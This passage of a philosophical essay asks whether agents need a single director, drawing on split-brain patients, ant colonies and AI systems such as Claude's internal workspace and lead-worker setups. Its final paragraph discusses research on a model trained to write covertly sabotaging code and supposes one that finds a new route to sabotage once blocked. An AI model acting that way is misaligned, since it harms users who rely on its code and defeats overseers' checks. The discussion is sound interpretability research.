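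Information may cross through deeper structures, which the surgeons leave intact. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side, though probably more over the upper arm than the fingers. Or the hemispheres may cue each other through the body. For example, if the right hemisphere receives a flash and the eyes shift slightly toward it, the left hemisphere can use that shift to locate the flash. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) argue that such cueing could explain Pinto's results without assuming that conscious control is unified.

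Two researchers showed how far cueing can go in a game they played with Joe. They flashed a digit on his left, so that he couldn't name it, and had him guess aloud. After each wrong guess, his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower number, until he said the right one. One can describe this as two agents talking, but De Haan and colleagues point out that it could also be one person who knows the answer and has trouble saying it.

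*Visual integration across fixation*, a later study of one patient, found that he could combine the two sides of his visual field deliberately but not automatically, and that he was unaware of the automatic failure. The study's explanation is that conscious processes stay unified while unconscious ones divide. This fits the results, but deliberate effort also allows more time for cues to pass, so the results don't rule out Volz and Gazzaniga's view.

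Unity of action depends on whether the movements on both sides of the body serve the same goal. The number of conscious subjects matters less than the dispute suggests, since two people can carry one urn together.

### Four patients and a centimetre of fibres

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested a new group of four patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them, TJ, NR and LJ. In the fourth, BT, the surgeon stopped early because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres at the back. Those fibres are normally involved in vision, so the researchers expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides, but no other information.

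In one test, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient showed where, either on the same hand or at the matching spot on the other. In a second test, patients named objects by feel. The scores are correct answers out of total trials.

| Patient | Touch shown on same hand | Touch shown on other hand | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
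| BT | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/5 | 4/5 |
| TJ | 26/26 | 4/30 | 6/6 | 0/1 |
| NR | 7/8 | 3/8 | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| LJ | 3/4 | 0/3 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

BT did as well as someone with an intact brain. TJ said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, though her left thumb found every touch on that hand's fingers.

TJ also had trouble making gestures such as a thumbs-up with her left hand when told to, and got 4 of 12 right. She got 9 of 9 when she could copy the experimenter's hand. Her left hand could make the gestures, but the spoken instructions did not reach whatever controlled it.

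Bekir and colleagues report no sign of the unified action that Pinto found. The touch test supports this conclusion because it varied which hand had to respond, and TJ's score of 4 out of 30 is hard to reconcile with unified control of both hands. The visual test is weaker evidence because patients gave all their answers aloud, whereas Pinto had compared spoken answers with answers from each hand. Several of the other scores are based on five or fewer trials. NR also made gestures and copied block patterns about equally well with either hand.

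Time since surgery may explain part of the disagreement. TJ, NR and LJ were tested 6 to 34 months after their operations. The patients in the earlier literature had lived with a split brain for many years, long enough to become good at cueing or to make more use of the deeper connections.

BT had also had six years to adapt. Brain scans by the same group, reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, showed coordinated activity across his hemispheres, and Fernandez quotes Miller as saying that his brain "looked like a normal brain, fully synchronized". Miller's group suspects that signals from the front of his brain now travel through the surviving fibres instead. That remains a guess, because the group studied only one patient and had no scans from the years in between. Earlier patients with a similar remnant showed some deficits, but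 researchers tested at least one of them within six months of surgery.

A thin channel can evidently be enough for two halves of a brain to act together, but it is less clear what this implies about directors. If a single executive system sits on one side, BT's fibres might carry its instructions to the other. But the two halves could equally coordinate by exchanging information, with neither in charge, which would be a heterarchy. Cueing would be an even plainer example of heterarchy, because a hemisphere that gets information from the movement of the eyes is using the body much as the arm of the robot Herbert used the robot's wheels.

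Aquinas can explain the divided perception fairly well. He holds that reason depends on the senses and imagination, which work through bodily organs, so damage to an organ can keep reason from considering what is in the left hand. He has more difficulty explaining how the patient's left hand can use the comb correctly, for an end and in response to a request, while the reason that speaks has no knowledge of it. He would have to say either that she has some understanding she can't express, or that she is combing her hair without a command from reason.

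Joe's drawing is also a problem for a simple version of Anscombe's test. If someone had asked him why he was drawing a hat, he could not have said, yet he was plainly drawing it because of the word he had seen. A follower of Anscombe could accept an answer from the left hand, such as pointing to "Texas" on a list. The action would then have an order of reasons even though Joe could not put it into words.

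Agreement between the two halves of the brain explains little about unity of action in split-brain patients. The halves occasionally fight but otherwise seem to want the same things, and patients mostly behave normally and say they feel unchanged. The halves lack information, which an agreement would not provide.

### Ants choosing a nest

*Temnothorax* ants live in small colonies, often in a crack in a rock, and have to move when the nest is damaged. Scouts search for a new site, and one that finds a good site leads a nestmate to it, sooner if the site is better. The nestmate inspects the site and may recruit others. When enough ants have gathered at one site, the scouts there begin to carry the rest of the colony to it, including the queen, without any one ant having compared the scouts' findings and decided for the colony.

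Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals*, tested how consistent such choices are. The ants prefer a dark nest with a narrow entrance. They were offered nest A, which was darker, and nest B, which had a narrower entrance. Sasaki and Pratt then added a decoy, a third nest that was clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other. A chooser with a settled ranking should not change its preference between A and B because of an option it would never take. Ants choosing alone did shift their preference when the decoy was present, but whole colonies did not.

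Sasaki and Pratt suggested that a colony avoids the mistake partly because most of its ants see only one site. An ant that has visited only nest A can't be swayed by how A compares with the decoy. The colony is therefore more consistent than its individual ants, whereas Harsanyi's theorem assumes parts whose rankings are already consistent.

The ant colony is the best of the three cases for goal-directed behaviour without a director, because it reaches a nest from many starting points and by many routes. The number of ants at a site triggers the carrying, but each scout applies this rule itself, and no process sets targets for all the scouts. The ants also don't bargain, since they all need the same nest and differ only in what they have seen.

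Whether the ant colony refutes the claim that a goal-directed agent must have a director depends on whether the colony is an agent. Aquinas would say it is many animals under a common order, like a people, and he could add that God directs them, as he said of the sheep. Consistent choices don't show that the colony is an agent, because a market could in principle be consistent without being one. It is also hard to say what would make the colony's move one action. Each ant carries a nestmate to a site, and as far as anyone knows, none of them does it to carry out a plan to move the colony.

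### Common interest and its limits

Okasha's explanation of why parts act as one applies at a different level. Biologists often treat an animal as an agent trying to reproduce. Okasha argues that this makes sense only if the animal has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they all contribute to one goal, its reproductive success. This requires the genes behind the traits to have the same evolutionary interests. They usually do, because most genes can reach the next generation only if the animal has offspring, and because animals have evolved ways to suppress genes that spread at the expense of the others.

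Some genes still spread at the organism's expense. Some males of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer sperm, which is bad for the fly but good for that X chromosome, since all the surviving sperm contain it. So the fly's sperm production serves the X, even though its courtship serves the fly's own reproduction. Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, but no goal of the mouse's own would explain the killing.

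Okasha applies the idea to single organisms, but it extends to colonies fairly well. Where workers pass on their genes mainly through the queen, they share an interest in the nest, though not perfectly. Honeybee workers sometimes lay eggs of their own, and other workers eat those eggs, which keeps the colony working for the queen's offspring. As Okasha notes, the bee that eats an egg does not want this outcome and is only responding to her hormones.

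Common interest therefore explains why selection favours parts that work together, but not how they coordinate at a given moment. Selection could produce a central executive, as perhaps in primates, or a quorum rule at a nest. So Okasha's account doesn't compete with any of the five positions. It does put a condition on the theory of agreement, because parts with opposed evolutionary interests, such as the fly's X and Y chromosomes, can't make contracts and must be restrained some other way.

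Unity of purpose is also different from unity of action. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp its jaws to the tip, where a grazing sheep may swallow them both. The ant's purposes are divided, since it forages for its own benefit and climbs for the fluke's, but the climb is orderly throughout.

The patient whose hands conflicted over how many fingers to hold up is the reverse case. Both hands and both hemispheres carried the same genes and depended equally on her survival. Her hands interfered with each other because one side of her brain no longer received information about what the other was doing.

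## Whether artificial agents have a single director

Researchers can read the information that one process in an artificial agent passes to another and change it before it arrives. This gives them a more direct way to test whether the agent has a single director than they have with an octopus or a split-brain patient. The answer may differ between a single model, a system in which one model assigns work to others, and a group that behaves as one agent.

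### A workspace inside one model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a shared list of numbers and adds to it, and the final list determines what the model writes next.

Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain consists of many separate, specialised processes, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a "global workspace" that all these processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something that does the same job in Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

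Their method measures how a small change at one layer affects what the model says, either immediately or later. For each layer *l*, they calculate

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*l*),

where *h*(*l*) is the list of numbers at that layer and *h*(final) is the list at the last one. They average over a thousand prompts to find what a pattern of activity generally disposes the model to say, whatever its use in one particular text. The result is a ranked list of words for any moment in the model's processing. The J-space is the part of the model's activity that a small number of these words can account for. It never makes up more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activity.

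When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the J-space, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it there with "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time.

There is good but uneven evidence of broadcasting, in which many processes can use the same item. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the answer that fit the new concept 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had been only weakly present.

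### Whether the workspace gives orders

In the France experiment, the J-space seems to work like a hospital noticeboard. When staff read there that a ward has closed, porters take patients elsewhere and the kitchen sends up fewer meals, although the notice doesn't assign those tasks. Similarly, "China" determines which country the question is about, while the prompt determines whether the model gives a capital or a language.

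Some of the J-space's contents are more like instructions. The model followed the line "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was in the J-space before the second line began. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. The planned rhyme had set a target for the choice of that earlier word, much as the upper loop set the tilt of the teapot.

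A workspace can therefore hold a target that other processes serve. But much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. It still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when they asked it to.

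The model also bypasses the J-space when it breaks lines at a regular width. It has to keep track of the number of characters to do this, but the count doesn't appear in the J-space. If someone asks how long a line is, the count does appear there, and changing it changes the model's answer but not where it would break the line.

These results also show that other processes determine what enters the J-space. When a model is told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appears there. Whatever selects the contents would be a better candidate for a director than the workspace, but the experiments do not identify a single process that does this. A model that has only learned to continue text already has the workspace. Further training to make it an assistant adds the assistant's reactions, such as concern about a user's safety.

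The strongest evidence that the J-space governs conduct comes from another training experiment. Researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the new representations from the J-space. This shows that the contents of the J-space can guide behaviour, but not that the J-space is the director, since other parts of the model may be using and applying those contents.

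Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, discussed the work with one of its authors while the paper was still being revised. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call it a landmark but point out important differences from the brain. Loops between brain areas keep information in the human workspace active. While the model processes a token, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer can't correct an early one until the model writes a token and then processes it. The model's workspace is therefore a poor match for a director that continuously corrects the processes below it.

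The workspace may still help a model settle on one thing at a time. Dehaene and Naccache report that about 25 words can be active in the J-space at once, but that together they express only about six distinct ideas. When the evidence is ambiguous, early layers represent both possibilities and the J-space quickly settles on one. Such competition could make the model's behaviour consistent without a separate process to choose the winner, as McCulloch's loops did when one shut off another.

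### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a single director pursued one goal throughout, we might expect a model's failures to resemble one another. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, distinguish consistent failures from inconsistent ones using a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. Suppose three machines should each pour 200 millilitres of tea:

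| Machine | Three pours (ml) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 230, 230, 230 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 210, 230, 250 | 900 | 267 | 0.23 |
| C | 170, 200, 230 | 0 | 600 | 1 |

Machine A behaves as if it had the wrong target, while machine C is right on average but unreliable. In a multiple-choice test, bias is a tendency to pick a particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to change answers between attempts.

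The paper takes its title from Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently, so a single goal describes them less well. In an artificial test environment, Hägele and colleagues found that variance came to dominate the error as models grew. This is some evidence against the expectation that capable models will fail mainly by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, since failures dominated by variance would look more like industrial accidents.

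Error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, can rise while a model gets better at reaching its goal. If bias² falls from 900 to 30 and variance from 300 to 70, error-incoherence rises from 0.25 to 0.7, even though the total error falls from 1,200 to 100.

Scatter in a model's answers doesn't rule out a director either, since a darts player whose throws land all over the board may be aiming at the bull's-eye every time. Consistency isn't evidence enough for a director, because *Temnothorax* colonies, which have no single director, choose nests more consistently than single ants do. Nagel's persistence would be a more useful test. A model with a stable goal should get back on course after being disrupted in the middle of a task, even if its final answers vary.

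### A lead and its workers

Some AI systems contain several models, or several copies of one. A lead model divides up a task and writes instructions for worker models, which report back. Suppose someone asks such a system whether any of three kettles is known to catch fire. The lead assigns one worker to each kettle and then writes an answer from the workers' reports.

For this task, the lead agent is a director as defined here because it determines what each worker looks for and why. The workers choose their own searches, just as the workers in Dayan and Hinton's maze learned for themselves how to go east.

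An ordinary program, called a *harness*, surrounds the models. Boer and Sileno explain in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that the harness runs the decision loop, manages memory, calls tools such as search engines, handles errors and enforces security limits. It can stop the lead at any moment, but it does not determine what the workers should find out about kettles. So the process with final control over the others need not be the one that sets their goal.

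Workers are also less closely connected than the circuits inside one model. Those circuits can read the J-space, but a worker receives only the text that the lead or the harness sends it, even if the lead and worker are copies of the same model. In this respect, the lead and worker resemble the two halves of a split brain, which can communicate only through a few narrow channels.

A lead improves the result only if it is reliable enough. Suppose each of three workers has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake, and the answer is right only if all their reports are right. Without checking, the answer is right 0.9³, or 73 per cent, of the time. If the lead catches and corrects half the mistakes, this rises to 0.95³, or 86 per cent. But if the lead also misunderstands one request in five and gives every worker the wrong task, the figure falls to 0.8 × 0.86, or 69 per cent, which is worse than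 using three fixed assignments and no lead.

Mistakes are harder to catch when the checker resembles the writer. Boer and Sileno argue that a model checking text written by a copy of itself, given the same information, will treat the text as its own and defend it. They recommend giving the checker only part of the information the writer had. They also cite a study in which job candidates were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted if they wrote their CVs with the same model that the recruiter used to assess them.

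Letting the lead judge its own success creates a further danger. Writing about institutions, Boer and Sileno warn that an actor that both gives directions and interprets the results can interpret them to suit its commitments. A lead that assigns the kettle research and then decides whether that research is adequate is in the same position.

Systems can also combine specialised programs without directing them. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, ran many question-answering programs and used a learned scoring method to choose among their answers. The scoring method didn't control what any program looked for.

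Researchers on multi-agent systems tried to avoid any central controller, because dependence on one can make a system brittle. Boer and Sileno find few practical successes from that work. They add that many components called agents in current systems have little autonomy and belong to a centrally organised workflow. This suggests that a director is often convenient for engineers, but it doesn't show that a system must have one, since the difficulty of doing without one may lie in the methods researchers have tried.

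### When several agents count as one

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a way to tell whether a group acts as one agent without having to find a leader. They compare a detailed causal model of the group, which includes every member and how each responds to the others, with a simple one that contains a single agent pursuing a single utility function.

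The simple model is a valid description of the group if, for every change *y* that the comparison covers,

summary of (detailed model after *y*) = simple model after (summary of *y*).

A description of a group as an agent must predict what the group would do in different circumstances, as well as what it does now. Anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish such trivial cases from non-trivial agents, which must also change their behaviour in response to some change around them.

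The main example is a common type of learning program called actor-critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic is set up only to predict accurately and the actor only to get a high prediction, so neither has reward itself as its goal.

Suppose the actor can press one of two buttons. The left button turns on a green light 30 per cent of the time, and the right one does so 80 per cent of the time. A reward follows 90 per cent of the time if the light comes on, and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The critic's best predictions are:

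- left: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34
- right: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The actor therefore presses the right button. If we reverse the rewards, so that the green light makes a reward unlikely, the predictions become 0.66 and 0.26, and the actor presses the left button. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for changes like these, the pair is equivalent to a single agent that maximises reward.

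The goal of obtaining reward clearly belongs to the whole program but to neither the actor nor the critic. The critic strongly influences the actor, but it would work equally well whichever button the actor pressed. Engineers arranged the parts to pursue reward together, as Brooks arranged the layers of his robot, and nothing inside the program has to direct them toward it.

Two agents that share a goal may still not act as one. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets two points if both choose 1, one point if both choose 0, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent choosing for both would always pick 1 for each. The pair behaves like that single agent if each chooses assuming that the other will adapt.

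Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new results by treating each country as a single agent. They compared the errors in these predictions with the errors from assuming the change had no effect.

| How each country decides | Change in prediction error |
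|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the greatest total benefit | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

Under the random rule, each decision has one director, yet the countries behave least like single agents. The director changes from one decision to the next, and so do the preferences behind the decisions. Some of this failure occurs because a random draw is hard to predict. Still, the example shows that having one director for each decision doesn't produce an agent whose decisions are consistent over time.

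### One voice for many processes

A system can easily look like one agent to its users. Boer and Sileno point out that a harness can hide the work of many components behind a single interface. The person asking about kettles gets one answer, whether one model wrote it or four contributed. The law places duties on the company that provides or uses the system, however many parts the system has.

A single, consistent reply from a system of several models is weak evidence that the models pursue one goal. A tester could check by secretly giving one worker model a false report that the kettle it is assessing is safe. If the other models detect that the report conflicts with their findings, and investigate, the system is protecting its answer against a disturbance. If they simply copy the report into the reply, the unity may come mostly from the wrapper, the software that combines their outputs.

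*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions, but to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. The Sokoban network, whose moves changed when researchers changed its internal plans, is a good candidate for the latter. The causal test leaves open whether a system has such mechanisms, because a group can behave exactly like an agent with a certain goal even if none of its parts stores that goal.

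### Whether the director is the user

A follower of Aquinas may object that the director is to be found outside the system. Davison (2024), in *Tools are for the worker*, proposes that machine learning is an instrument in the scholastic sense, like the carpenter's saw, so the people who make and use the system have the primary place. Davison doesn't belittle instruments, since they let people do things they couldn't do otherwise.

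The proposal fits simple uses well. When a woman has a model translate a letter to her German aunt, the model is an instrument that supplies the German, while the purpose of the letter comes from her. On this view, a lead model and its workers would be a longer chain of instruments, like the arm and stick of the man under the walnut tree. Only the user would be directing in the full sense, however many instructions passed between the models.

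In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat goal-directedness as a system's capacity to have or acquire goals and to use its own resources to achieve them. They accept that people set most of the goals of present AI agents, as a passenger tells a self-driving taxi where to go. But the passenger doesn't specify the turns, and the taxi must sometimes avoid an accident without time to consult anyone. They add that agency doesn't require someone else to set the final goals, since people and other animals form and revise their own.

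They also describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It played better as its developers removed human input, and it found entirely new moves. Aquinas identifies the principal cause by what the effect resembles, a test that is hard to apply here because nobody had AlphaZero's moves in mind before it made them. A Thomist could say that the moves still serve a human end, winning at chess, but then the user or maker supplies the end but not the design.

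The strongest version of the reply is that where a goal comes from doesn't settle whose goal it is. Aquinas held that the will's first inclination comes from nature or a higher cause, but that a person still commands his own acts. So a Thomist can't dismiss the taxi's agency just because a passenger chose its destination. A better objection is that the taxi doesn't understand the destination as an end, which is the reason Aquinas gave for denying command to the sheep.

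That position is easier to defend, but it makes the taxi more like the sheep than the saw. A saw stops when the carpenter lets go, whereas the taxi keeps avoiding obstacles and heading for the station while its passenger sleeps. Like the soldier, the taxi is an instrument only in Aquinas's broad sense, because it also moves itself. The passenger directs the journey by choosing the destination, and the taxi's own processes direct the steering.

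Davison's proposal is hardest to apply when a system serves an end that its user does not share. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to write malicious code and found the words "secretly" and "trick" in its J-space. A programmer who asks this model for help directs it to write code, but she doesn't direct the sabotage. Davison can say that the trainers directed the sabotage, since they intended it. If ordinary training produced the same disposition by accident, neither a maker nor a user would have directed the model to sabotage code. A Thomist could call the disposition a defect, like the warp in a saw that cuts crooked. But if the model found another way to sabotage the code after someone blocked its first attempt, which a warped saw cannot do, it would show signs of pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.
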